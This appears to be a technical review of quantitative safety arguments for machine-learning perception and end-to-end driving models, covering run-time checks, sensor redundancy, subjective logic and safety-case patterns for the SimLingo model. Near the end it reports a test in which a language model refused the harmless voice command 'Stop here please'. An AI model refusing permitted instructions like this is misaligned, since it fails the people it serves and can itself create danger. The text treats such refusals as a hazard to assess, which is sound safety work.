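A run-time check helps a safety argument more when developers can calculate how much risk it removes. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) includes such checks in an argument with two separate lines of reasoning.

In one line of argument, the developers claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which requires them to keep removing weaknesses as long as the effort is reasonable. In the other, they claim that the probability of a dangerous failure is below a numerical target.

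Neither line is enough by itself. A team may do everything practicable and still have a detector that misses too many people. A target can also be undemanding, for example when a warning system is added where there was none before. The team could then meet the target without making easy improvements.

Work on the design and training of the model supports only the ALARP line, because it removes weaknesses without showing how often the remaining ones cause errors. The numerical line relies on the specification, the tests and the checks made while the system runs. A table of causes and countermeasures would therefore fit best in the ALARP line. If the table omits a cause, the numerical line can still hold, because representative tests also count misses from unlisted causes.

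### Splitting up the failure probability

A trained model normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so its failures are not random in the way a wire breaking is. The probability in the numerical line refers to how often the car encounters an image that the model gets wrong.

Kläs and colleagues use the example of a stop-sign detector for public roads in Germany. It may miss a stop sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2 per cent of cases, and they want 99.99 per cent confidence in this. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, the detector can miss no more than 148. They then add other influences one by one and calculate the highest miss rate that the test may still allow:

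| Influence added | Permitted miss rate |
|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use falls outside the intended scope | 0.15% |
| A run-time check catches at least 30% of the misses | 0.21% |
| A location check catches about half of the use outside the scope | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The detector is outside its scope when, for example, the car crosses the border into France or encounters a redesigned sign. Nobody can collect a representative sample of such cases, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails in them. They estimate the frequency of these cases from fleet data and expert judgement, and expect it to rise over the years.

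The run-time check in the example caught 85 of about 200 misses, or 42 per cent. Kläs and colleagues count only 30 per cent because the sample is small and they want high confidence. Burton calls the share of misses that a check catches "diagnostic coverage". Wrong labels can hide misses from the test, as with the half-hidden pedestrians.

A slightly more cautious version of their formula is:

$$p_{unsafe} \le o\,(1-d_o) + m\,(1-d) + \ell$$

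Here $o$ is the probability of use outside the scope, and $d_o$ is the share of such use that the car recognises. $m$ is the detector's miss rate in the test, $d$ is the share of these misses that the run-time check catches, and $\ell$ is the rate of wrong labels.

The following example for the valet-parking detector is invented. The target is at most 0.0010 unrecognised misses per encounter with a pedestrian.

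| Term | Probability | Caught at run time | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use outside the scope | 0.0004 | 50% | 0.0002 |
| Misses within the scope | 0.0015 | 60% | 0.0006 |
| Misses hidden by wrong labels | 0.0003 | No credit | 0.0003 |
| Total | 0.0022 | | 0.0011 |

The detector narrowly misses the target. Kläs and colleagues would assume that the run-time check also reduces the hidden misses, which would lower the total to 0.00092 and meet the target. But the team measured the 60 per cent figure on misses that the test revealed. The check may be less effective for people who are hard to label, such as someone mostly hidden behind a pillar, so this assumption needs its own evidence.

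The formula also shows when further work on the model is pointless. If unrecognised use outside the scope reached 0.0010, even a perfect detector would not meet the target, and the team would have to improve the location or weather checks.

### What each measure protects against

Architectural measures counter different causes, and nearly all of them make the system less available. They can also fail at the same moment as the model:

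| Measure | Causes it counters | Cost in availability | How it can fail with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of inputs and ODD | Damaged sensors; use in untested conditions | Refusals and stops near the limits | The check depends on the same dirty camera |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Gaps in the training data; changes after release | Stops for harmless novelties | A dangerous image looks familiar to both |
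| Plausibility checks | Brief or physically impossible errors | Slower reactions, or stops when the checks disagree with the model | The error is steady and looks plausible |
| Second sensing channel | Weaknesses of one sensor or one model | More false braking if either channel can brake alone | The object or the weather is difficult for both |
| Lower speed or safe stop | Many causes, if the car detects a problem or keeps to a fixed limit | Longer trips and blocked lanes | The model misses someone and nothing triggers the stop |

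Developers can measure how well some input checks work. In the stop-sign example, the car can compare its position with the German border, and records of past trips show how often cars cross it. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are harder to assess. Kläs and colleagues point out that developers have a representative sample of inputs from inside the scope but none from outside it, so developers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm but cannot establish what share of unfamiliar inputs it catches. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence and giving them no credit in the calculation.

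How the system reacts to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, ignored objects that its check flagged as unfamiliar, including a construction worker. A valet-parking car could stop for such objects instead, which would be safer for the worker. But if it stopped on a ramp every time someone wore an unusual jacket, it would block the car park, with no driver on board to move it.

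Plausibility checks often wait for several consistent readings, which takes time. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, this filtering causes most of the delay before emergency braking. BMW's engineers keep the filtering because the car would otherwise brake too often when it didn't need to.

A second sensor seldom duplicates everything the first one does. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes cameras, laser scanners and radars as "overlapping but non-equivalent", because each preserves a different part of the information the car needs. A radar can confirm that something stands at the roadside, but it cannot read the word "STOP". A car whose sensors are working overall can also have too little information about one area around it, such as the space beside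 a rear wheel.

Reducing speed helps with many causes of error because it gives the car more time to react and makes collisions less severe. In BMW's example, the car has to react to a vehicle that has stopped partly in its lane. A simulation estimated about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, roughly seven times the rate assumed for human drivers in traffic jams. The main problem was late detection at high speed. A lower general speed limit would have made the function unavailable too often, so the engineers limited the car's speed relative to traffic in the neighbouring lanes, where the congestion came from.

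Stopping as a fallback can fail for the same reason as the function it replaces. If a car slides out of its lane on ice and then brakes, the ice also lengthens the braking distance.

### Two votes out of three

BMW's system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The framework's method is shown on a simplified example with illustrative numbers, in which the car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a laser scanner and a radar) detect one. An error in a single sensor therefore can't prevent a necessary stop or cause a false one.

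In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. No misses in 1,000 encounters does not mean that a sensor never fails, so the calculation adds one to the misses and two to the encounters. The estimated probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is

$$p = p_1p_2(1-p_3) + p_1p_3(1-p_2) + p_2p_3(1-p_1) + p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

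or about 1 in 91,000. To get the same estimate by testing only the finished system, the team would need about 91,000 encounters without a miss. The framework rounds this to 100,000 and concludes that the architecture reduces the amount of data needed by a factor of 100.

The reduction in testing grows as the target becomes stricter. For the partly blocked lane, the framework allows a failure probability of 5 in 10 million, which would take 2 million flawless trials of the whole system to demonstrate. By the same formulas, about 2,450 trials in which no sensor fails would be enough, which is fewer by a factor of about 800. These factors are calculated, and BMW does not report how much testing the real project saved.

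### When the channels fail together

The calculation is correct only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, two sensors miss the pedestrian at once, perhaps because of an unusual object. The system then misses at least one pedestrian in 10,000, about nine times the calculated rate. A test with 1,000 encounters has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. The team would need the same 91,000 encounters it had hoped to avoid to show by testing alone that joint misses are as rare as calculated.

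Developers therefore have to support independence in other ways. In BMW's example, they use sensors that work on different physical principles, train the sensors' neural networks on separate data, and check the shared software tools for errors. This helps, but according to the framework, radar and laser scanners can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background.

Training networks on separate data is a weak safeguard against shared errors when they process the same kind of input. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained several neural networks to recognise handwritten characters and objects in small photographs, varying the training data, the design and the starting values. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation of about 0.60, where 1 means that they always fail together. If two channels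 each miss 0.2 per cent of pedestrians with that correlation, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.12 per cent of encounters, 300 times as often as independent channels would.

Gottschalk and colleagues could train the networks to reduce their average correlation to zero, but this made each network less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but still did not achieve the full saving in test data that independence would allow. These are toy tasks, and a real camera and radar may well be less correlated. Still, the effect is large enough that each project has to demonstrate independence.

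One remedy is to allow for dependence in the statistics. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a beta-binomial model that includes correlated sensor errors. The paper also requires an analysis of independence before developers set a separate target for each channel. According to the BMW framework, the strength of the dependence is hard to estimate because the failures are so rare.

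Its own approach is to look for the shared causes and include them in a Bayesian network. The engineers list the factors that might affect a sensor and vary them in experiments. In an example with simulated data, they study how four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects the vehicle blocking the lane. They find two that matter by changing one factor at a time in 100 experiments. With 96 experiments spread over all 16 combinations of high and low values, they also find a third, the angle of the blocking vehicle. The earlier experiments had varied the angle only at low speed, where it had no effect. A factor with a weak effect stays in the network if it affects several sensors.

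Whether the sensors fail independently also depends on the ODD. The blocked-lane example assumes that other monitors detect extreme weather and failed components, and that the car then stops or asks the driver to take over. If the weather monitor fails, the car continues in conditions where several sensors are likely to fail together, and the calculated failure probability no longer applies.

BMW's framework adds human checks after release. For example, a team could work around the clock to analyse every automatic safety stop in the fleet and switch the function off on a stretch of road where unexpected stops accumulate. This analysis can reveal a shared weakness that the experiments missed, but only if the car detected that something was wrong.

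## A measured detection rate of 99.5 per cent and the doubts about it

How much a safety argument relies on a detector or a run-time check depends on test results, and readers have to decide how far to trust those results. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) discusses an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024). In the example, a detector needs a detection rate of at least 98 per cent, and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, which is 99.5 per cent.

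Chance can have distorted this result only slightly. At 95 per cent confidence, the sampling error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.995 \times 0.005}{40{,}000}} \approx 0.0007$$

or about 0.07 percentage points in either direction, so the detector seems to beat its target easily. But a check of 1,000 labels found that 3 were wrong. The supplier of the test data also gave a figure for how well the data represent real operation, and nobody has verified it. The sampling error includes neither problem, and another 40,000 tests on data from the same source would not solve them.

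### Sources of assurance uncertainty

Burton and Herd use "assurance uncertainty" for a lack of knowledge about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. For a measured detection rate, this means not knowing how far the test result differs from the rate in operation, where common inputs affect the rate more than rare ones.

They trace the uncertainty to the input space and task, the data, and the model. Each depends on the one before it. A detection rate means little if the test data are poor, and judging the data requires a good description of what the detector will encounter. In the example, the wrong labels are a data problem. The supplier's figure concerns both the data and the input space, because a dataset can only be representative of conditions that somebody has described.

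Burton and Herd compare different kinds of doubt using a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. Levels 1 and 2 cover randomness and statistical confidence, which the 0.07 percentage points express. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant enough to support a probability at all. Level 4 concerns how well the engineers understand the system and its surroundings, and they can at best rank that understanding as better or worse. An argument deserves high confidence if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels. The 99.5 per cent result is excellent at levels 1 and 2 but weak at level 3.

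### How subjective logic lowers the estimate

Subjective logic is a way of calculating with probabilities that keeps a lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, explain how to apply it to test results. An opinion consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. After $r$ passed and $s$ failed tests, they are:

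$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Before any tests, the uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as results come in. To get a single estimate, the analyst usually adds half the uncertainty to the belief.

Doubts about the evidence enter as a further opinion, about whether the test result deserves trust. If the belief that it does is $t$, the analyst discounts the original opinion:

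$$b' = t\,b, \qquad d' = t\,d, \qquad u' = 1 - b' - d'$$

Distrust does not turn passed tests into failed ones. It moves some of the weight of both into uncertainty.

In the 99.5 per cent example, this method lowers the estimate to 98.76 per cent and puts the lower confidence bound below the target of 98 per cent. One can reproduce the estimate by discounting twice, with $t = 997/1{,}002$ for the label check and $t = 0.99$ for the supplier's figure. The other numbers in the table follow from this reconstruction:

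| Evidence included | Belief | Uncertainty | Estimate | Lower bound (95% range) | Equivalent number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.9950 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% | 40,000 |
| With the label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% | 395 |
| With the supplier's figure | 0.9801 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% | 131 |

The last column gives the number of tests that would leave the same uncertainty if nobody doubted the labels or the data. After both discounts, the 40,000 tests provide no more certainty than about 131 such tests would. Further tests would hardly help, because the uncertainty cannot fall below 0.0149 however many the team runs. Verifying the supplier's figure would help much more. If the team could trust it completely, the lower bound would return to 98.2 per cent and the detector would meet its target.

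Herd and Burton had earlier applied the method to a network that recognises roadworks signs, so that a car can hand control back to the driver before a construction site. The network found 470 of 480 signs, or 98 per cent. With so few signs, the lower bound of the 95 per cent range is 95.6 per cent. Discounting for calibration (how well the network's confidence scores match its actual success) lowers this bound to 94 per cent. They then varied the share of relevant combinations of weather, light and road conditions that the data cover. The lower bound was 91 per cent when the data covered 99 per cent of the combinations, and 70 per cent when they covered 90 per cent.

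The discount for calibration is questionable. Herd and Burton reason that poor calibration can lead to misclassified signs and so distort the measured rate. But the test has already counted any misses that poor calibration caused, so it is unclear why the estimate should fall again. Wrong labels are different because they can leave misses uncounted. The formulas work the same way in both cases, so the analyst has to decide which doubts are relevant to the result.

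### A confidence argument for each weak point

Engineers can also deal with such doubts in words. In 2011, Hawkins and three colleagues proposed assurance claim points, marks on an argument diagram that show where a reader has to take something on trust. Each mark leads to a separate confidence argument, so the main argument can stay focused on why the system is safe. Engineers can attach a mark to an assumption or other context, a piece of evidence, or an inference from one claim to another.

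According to Burton and Herd, a confidence argument has to give grounds for believing the point, identify the remaining doubts, and show that these are too small to cause concern. In the 99.5 per cent example, the points might be:

| Place of the mark | What the reader has to accept | Remaining doubt | Possible support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The description of the operating conditions is correct | New types of vehicle or clothing | Records from cars in service |
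| Evidence | The detector really passed 99.5% of these tests | 3 wrong labels in 1,000 | A larger check by other people |
| Inference | A detector that does well on these data does well on the road | The supplier's unverified figure | A test on independently collected data |

The team can complete the confidence argument for the labels with simple arithmetic. It can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.8 per cent of all labels are wrong. Even if every wrong label hid a missed detection, the true rate on these data would be 98.7 per cent, still above the target. The team has no comparable limit for the inference, because it has no grounds for believing the supplier. It reaches the same diagnosis as with subjective logic, but doesn't have to express its trust in the supplier as a number.

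Burton and Herd recommend addressing doubts about the description of the input space by narrowing the assumptions about the environment or collecting observations over a longer period in operation.

### Why the mix of tests matters

A dataset can be unrepresentative even though every image in it is realistic and correctly labelled. Suppose a detector makes errors on 0.2 per cent of images by day and 4 per cent at night. If 1 per cent of the test images show night scenes, the measured error rate is

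$$0.99 \times 0.2\% + 0.01 \times 4\% \approx 0.24\%.$$

If 5 per cent of the driving takes place at night, the error rate in use is

$$0.95 \times 0.2\% + 0.05 \times 4\% = 0.39\%.$$

With 40,000 test images, the sampling error of the first figure is only 0.05 percentage points, so the wrong mix distorts the result three times as much as chance is likely to.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, offer a method that corrects for the mix. The work was led from the University of Liverpool, and its aim is to estimate the probability that a model misclassifies the next input it receives in operation. Developers divide the input space into small regions, estimate from operating data how likely the next input is to fall in each, and measure how often the model errs there. They then add up the results:

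$$\lambda \approx \sum_i p_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of use in region $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the model's error rate in that region.

To measure $\lambda_i$, developers can make many small changes to an image whose correct label they know. Images of different kinds of object usually differ by much more than these changes. In the image collections that earlier researchers examined, a slightly altered picture of a stop sign was still a picture of a stop sign. The altered images can therefore keep the original label, and nobody has to label them by hand. Developers have to compare the model's answers with that label and not just check that they stay the same, because, as Dong and colleagues point out, a model that answers "dog" to every picture is stable but useless.

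A team can also use the weighting to decide where to test. In the example with 1 per cent night images, only 400 of the 40,000 images were taken at night. The team can correct the mix afterwards and obtain an estimate of 0.39 per cent, but so few night images leave a sampling error of about 0.10 percentage points. Testing 20,000 day images and 20,000 night images instead would reduce that error to 0.06 percentage points.

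The shares of use are hard to obtain. A team can learn from trip records how much driving takes place at night, but a camera image has so many pixels that nobody can collect data from every small region of possible images. The estimate of how often each region occurs then depends on the operating data, which may be no better than the supplier's figure in the earlier example. Dong and colleagues also assume that successive inputs are independent, but the frames of a video are not independent.

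*CUBICS* (2026) divides the operating domain into situations and uses subjective logic to keep a separate opinion about the component for each one. The method updates these opinions while the system runs. If it is uncertain which situation the system is in, new evidence counts only in part. In a trial with a YOLO detector and a collection of driving images, the method exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that did not show in a single overall rate. So far it covers only one component at a time and only pass-or-fail outcomes.

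### Driving without a collision

Driving the finished car on real roads avoids several of these problems. Nobody has to label the images, and if the fleet drives where customers will drive, the mix of conditions is right too. But to support a claim of at most one collision in 3.85 million kilometres with 95 per cent confidence, the fleet has to cover about 11.6 million kilometres without a collision. The distance is three times as long because a fleet whose collision rate is just above the limit has a probability of about $e^{-3}$, or 5 per cent, of covering it without a collision.

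Most fleets that meet the target would still fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as required, with one collision in 7.7 million kilometres, has only about a 22 per cent chance of driving 11.6 million kilometres without one. If it has a single collision, the distance it needs rises to about 18 million kilometres. Claims about fatal accidents need far longer distances, because fatal accidents are much rarer than collisions in general.

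The result also applies only to the software and conditions that were tested. If the developers retrain the model halfway through the test, they have to argue that the earlier kilometres still count. They have to make the same argument if the system is used in a different city or a snowier winter.

Dong and colleagues note that studies based on road data usually ignore what engineers know about the learned components inside the car. A Bayesian calculation can start from that knowledge, which reduces the distance the fleet has to drive. The claim then also depends on the component tests, so the doubts about labels and representativeness apply again.

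### Arguments that record their own objections

Another approach is to write the doubts into the safety argument, next to the claims they threaten. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, calls them defeaters. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use defeaters in a set of argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, covering autonomous systems with machine learning. They distinguish two types:

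- A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. For the detector, it might be a test on night images in which the detection rate was 96 per cent.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the support is good enough, such as the supplier's unverified figure. The claim may still be true.

The developers have to improve the detector or narrow the claim if a test fails, and obtain better evidence if a figure is unverified. As they answer each objection, they add new claims and evidence to the case. They must openly accept any remaining objection as a residual risk.

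Bloomfield and colleagues suggest finding defeaters by looking for missing hazards, insufficient test coverage and personal bias. They also recommend writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. This guards against a common weakness of safety cases, whose writers want the system to pass and tend to look for evidence in its favour. The team presented parts of their templates at workshops where outside experts could raise further objections.

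Assurance 2.0 also restricts the form of each step in the argument. An engineer may, for example, split a claim into parts, make it more precise, or replace it with an equivalent one. Each step needs a side claim justifying it. In the 99.5 per cent example, an engineer who replaces "the detector finds at least 98 per cent on the road" with "the detector finds at least 98 per cent in the test" must add the side claim that the test represents the road. This leaves an explicit gap in the argument where the supplier's figure should be.

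The goal of the method is confidence that no credible new information would overturn. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) finds that Assurance 2.0 still has weaknesses in measuring confidence, managing residual doubts and handling defeaters in practice. It also lacks a standard way to break a case down so that it covers all relevant concerns. The paper proposes a checklist from manufacturing that asks about people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and the environment at each stage of development. The checklist may help a team think of more objections, but, like a catalogue of causes, it can't show that none has been missed.

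Other notations allow something similar. The 2021 version of the Goal Structuring Notation standard includes a dialectic extension that lets an engineer draw a counter-argument against an element of the diagram or the link between two elements. If the counter-argument succeeds, the engineer marks its target as defeated. The reader can then see the objection and how much of the argument depends on the defeated part.

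Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, lists counter-arguments alongside its claims in tables. Its safety case covers hazards from the vehicle's architecture, driving behaviour and operation in service. A separate credibility assessment examines the reasoning from the top claim downwards and the evidence from the bottom upwards. Tables are easier to maintain than a very large diagram, but they may make it harder to follow how an objection to one claim affects the rest.

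How useful a written objection is depends on how well the team answers it. A team could list "the test data may not be representative", reply that the supplier is reputable, and close the entry. A reviewer could still find that reply and reject it, which would not be possible if the doubt had never been recorded.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

A method by Goodenough and colleagues expresses confidence in a claim as the share of objections, or defeaters, that the team has eliminated. If the team has eliminated three out of five, the confidence is 3/5. Herd and Burton stress that this does not mean 60 per cent. One of the two remaining defeaters may be fatal, and adding and answering ten trivial ones would raise the ratio to 13/15.

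Other methods aim for real probabilities. Some use Bayesian networks, and others use Dempster-Shafer theory, which, like subjective logic, separates disbelief from a lack of evidence. All of them need an expert to say how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim and each claim supports the next. *Safe AI* (2022) argues that engineers have "no plausible justification" for relying on the resulting numbers without strong evidence that they are trustworthy. Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and expect many teams to use qualitative judgement instead.

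The 99.5 per cent example supports this criticism. With the same evidence, the reconstructed estimate would be 99.36 per cent if the analyst added nine tenths of the uncertainty to the belief instead of half, and 98.01 per cent if the analyst added none. Adding half is a common convention for questions with two possible answers, but nobody believes that a detector they know nothing about has a detection rate of 50 per cent.

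The lower bound depends even more on what a trust of 0.99 means. Here are three interpretations, with the label errors included:

| Meaning of the 0.99 | Result |
|---|---|
| Weight in a subjective-logic discount | Estimate of 98.76%; about an 18% chance that the true rate is below 98% |
| A 1% chance that the test data are worthless as a guide to the road | Estimate of 98.76%; about a 1.5% chance that the true rate is below 98% |
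| Data that lack 1% of the conditions in use, with the detector failing in all of them | Rate of about 98.2% if every wrong label hides a miss |

In the second row, any detection rate is equally likely if the data or labels are worthless. The average is the same as in the first row, but almost all the probability stays close to 99.5 per cent. Subjective logic instead spreads the doubt smoothly around the estimate, which puts far more probability just below the target. A team could therefore accept or reject the detector depending on which meaning it chose, and the supplier's figure may not settle the question. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well such distributions match the actual statistical uncertainty.

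Defenders of the methods reply that a number can be useful without being accurate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the risk that people misuse advanced AI for cyberattacks, accepts that the method may not give a valid probability for the top claim. It may still help decision-makers compare versions of a case or find the weakest part of an argument. The detector example also supports this reply. The estimate and the lower bound vary with the assumptions, but in the subjective-logic calculation the supplier's figure remains the largest source of doubt under all three ways of sharing out the uncertainty. The team therefore learns that it should check the data before running more tests.

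Estimates are safest to compare when the team keeps its conventions fixed. If one group of engineers rates its trust in a supplier at 0.99 and another at 0.95, the estimate falls from 98.76 to 96.8 per cent although the detector is unchanged. A release threshold based on such an estimate would also reward optimistic ratings. A measured limit, like the one for the wrong labels, is more convincing for a release decision because someone else can repeat the check.

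Regularly checking earlier ratings against later experience, and updating them, could make the numbers more reliable. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the calculation to systems in operation. A team that trusted its supplier at 0.99 and then found a much higher error rate in service would have reason to lower its rating for the next dataset.

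### The work of assigning the numbers

Few practitioners use these methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a survey of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named any one of Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory as a way of gaining confidence. Practitioners have named the extra effort as a major barrier. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway criticised the lack of any empirical evidence that the numerical methods could work for large arguments.

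Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate the effort with a model. They took the typical size of an argument from six published cases, which had 370 elements on average, and counted the decisions an analyst would have to make. They assumed that sensible default settings would be enough for four in five steps of the argument. For a case with about 350 elements, the results are:

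| Method | Decisions | Hours | Hours spent rating evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus, which uses verbal levels of belief | 390 | 13 | 11 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 11 |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | 735 | 26 | 22 |

Diemert and Weber calculated the last column by assuming that each decision about a piece of evidence takes five minutes and each decision about how claims combine takes half a minute. They chose both times by intuition and describe the results as rough illustrations. Certus is their own method, and Diemert works for a company that sells tools for managing safety cases.

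The assumed times affect the size of the differences but not the order. Dempster-Shafer theory takes longest mainly because the analyst has to decide both whether to accept each piece of evidence and how firmly. If the analyst made both decisions within the same five minutes, the total would fall from 26 hours to about 15, only slightly more than for the Bayesian network. The order does change without default settings, because Certus could require more than 10,000 decisions, compared with 971 for the Bayesian network and 1,716 for Dempster-Shafer theory.

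Two or three working days would be little extra work for a project that already maintains an argument of this size. But five minutes is enough only for evidence that is easy to judge, such as whether somebody approved a document. At an hour for each of the 132 pieces of evidence, the Bayesian network would take about 135 hours. Rating the supplier's representativeness figure carefully would take more than an hour, because the team would first have to collect independent data to compare it with.

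## A driving model that spans perception and control

In the cases so far, the AI component had one job, such as finding pedestrians or estimating a battery's charge, and engineers could compare its output with a correct answer. Some newer driving systems have no separate detector and instead use an end-to-end model, which turns camera images directly into a path or a steering command. A vision-language-action (VLA) model does the same, but also takes in and produces text. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for one such model, SimLingo.

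*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name that drives in CARLA, the simulator from the valet-parking case. The model receives a camera image, the car's speed, a route and a text prompt, which may contain an instruction such as "change to the left lane". It produces a short commentary on what the car should do next and why, followed by two sets of points. One set gives the car's position every quarter of a second, and the other marks its path metre by metre. Two conventional controllers use the first set to control the car's acceleration and the second to steer.

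A setting called the Dreamer flag changes how the model treats instructions. With the flag on, SimLingo should plan to follow any instruction, even one to drive into a traffic cone. The developers use this mode to test how well it understands language, and don't execute the plans. With the flag off, it should reject unsafe instructions.

### Hazards that come from instructions

Yu and colleagues start with the hazard analysis and risk assessment that car makers use under ISO 26262. They list five functions of SimLingo: processing the camera image, reaching the destination, commenting on the drive, matching actions to language, and rejecting dangerous instructions. They then ask how each function could fail in nine situations, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking or reversing. In one example, a passenger tells the car to reverse, and the car obeys without adequately checking the situation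 and hits a pedestrian. They rate how severe, likely and controllable each hazardous event is, and write safety goals for the most important ones.

They also extend the method with "safe events", the expected results of following harmless instructions. Yu and colleagues justify this partly by noting that SimLingo would collect penalty points in the simulator if it ignored such instructions. A better reason is that refusing a harmless instruction can be as dangerous as obeying a harmful one. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* gives an example from its tests of voice control, in which someone said "Stop here please" and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request.

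The nine situations are all manoeuvres and don't include darkness, rain or pedestrians, so an analyst has to add the conditions that might trigger an error. The analysis ends with safety goals and does not trace malfunctions back to the training data or the model's design. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), driving models may hallucinate objects or misinterpret traffic semantics, which could lead to phantom braking or a missed pedestrian. These two weaknesses could partly explain how malfunctions arise.

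### Two patterns and the evidence for them

The top goal of the safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The context includes the CARLA simulator, a camera as the sensor, and other road users who behave randomly. Two of the sub-goals have reusable GSN patterns. Developers use the "reject instruction" pattern to argue, situation by situation, that the system rejects dangerous instructions. They use the "accept adequate instructions" pattern to argue in the same way that it follows safe ones. Both patterns contain placeholders for the details of a particular system.

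In this method, developers search the system's documents for suitable evidence for every goal at the bottom of the argument. Goals without adequate support show which safety requirements are still open. Existing documents are convenient, but the tests they describe may have measured something other than what the goal requires. For example, Renz and colleagues report that, with the Dreamer flag on, SimLingo planned the requested action for 73 per cent of test instructions. This result supports the claim that the model understands instructions, but it is weak evidence about whether the model rejects dangerous ones when the flag is off.

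An independent test gives more direct evidence on both patterns. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave several driving models six requests that conflicted with safety, such as parking in an occupied bay or following another car at less than one second's distance. SimLingo obeyed none of them, but none of its six drives counted as safe or as a proper refusal. A developer who recorded only disobedience would have scored it six out of six. The test is also so small that, even with no obedience in six cases, the result is compatible with a model that would obey up to 39 per cent of such requests, at 95 per cent confidence.

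Yu and colleagues present their method as an initial approach. They plan to develop patterns for ambiguous or hostile instructions, conflicts between inputs, and uncertainty, and to run case studies on other models. They conclude that whether an instruction is safe depends heavily on the situation, so developers have to label instructions explicitly as safe or dangerous.

Those labels may be a root cause of errors. Renz and colleagues created their labels by simulating the requested manoeuvre and checking for collisions, while keeping all other road users on fixed paths. If a real driver would swerve or brake in response, the label may be wrong.

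### Which steps of the argument survive

| Step | Pedestrian detector | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | The car fails to brake for a pedestrian | The same hazard, plus hazards from instructions |
| Define an error | A missed pedestrian | A path or speed that breaks a safety limit |
| Find the cause | Too few images of dark clothing, for example | The same cause, or a misread instruction, or poor planning |
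| Apply a countermeasure | Better images, or a radar | Better data or training, or a check on the planned path |
| Describe the inputs | Camera images | Images, speeds, routes and free text |
| Estimate the remaining risk | Uncorrected misses per encounter | Unsafe outcomes per drive |

The hazard analysis carries over almost unchanged because it concerns what the car does, whatever software it runs. Burton's contract can also apply to the whole model if the guarantee concerns the car's path. The guarantee might require the car to stay at least a metre away from every pedestrian, which a simulator can check because it records where everybody is.

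However, there is often no single correct path. A car behind a parked van may wait or pass it, and both can be safe. The model's earlier choices also determine what the camera captures next, so small errors can build up. Renz and colleagues point out that there is no evidence that results on recorded images transfer to tests in which the model drives.

Finding the cause is harder still. Suppose SimLingo accelerates towards a pedestrian at dusk after the passenger says "speed up". The model may have missed the pedestrian, given the instruction more weight than the danger, or planned poorly for another reason. If SimLingo had a separate detector, engineers could check its output and rule out at least one explanation.

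Engineers can still run paired tests like those with bright and dark coats, repeating the scene without the instruction or without the pedestrian and comparing the paths. This identifies what triggered the error, but not which gap in the training data left the model vulnerable to it.

### Two countermeasures that developers measured

Even for this kind of model, developers can complete some rows of a table of causes with an observed error, a suspected cause and a comparison with and without the remedy. Renz and colleagues noticed steering problems in turns and around obstacles when the model predicted only timed positions. They added the separate path points, which also give the model something to learn from while the car is standing still. In tests of a version without language, the driving score rose by 40 per cent and collisions with stationary objects fell to zero.

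In their other example, a model trained with only one instruction and one matching action per scene can infer the action from the image and ignore the words. The developers therefore simulated several instructions and actions for the same scene. The model then followed far more instructions in their own tests.

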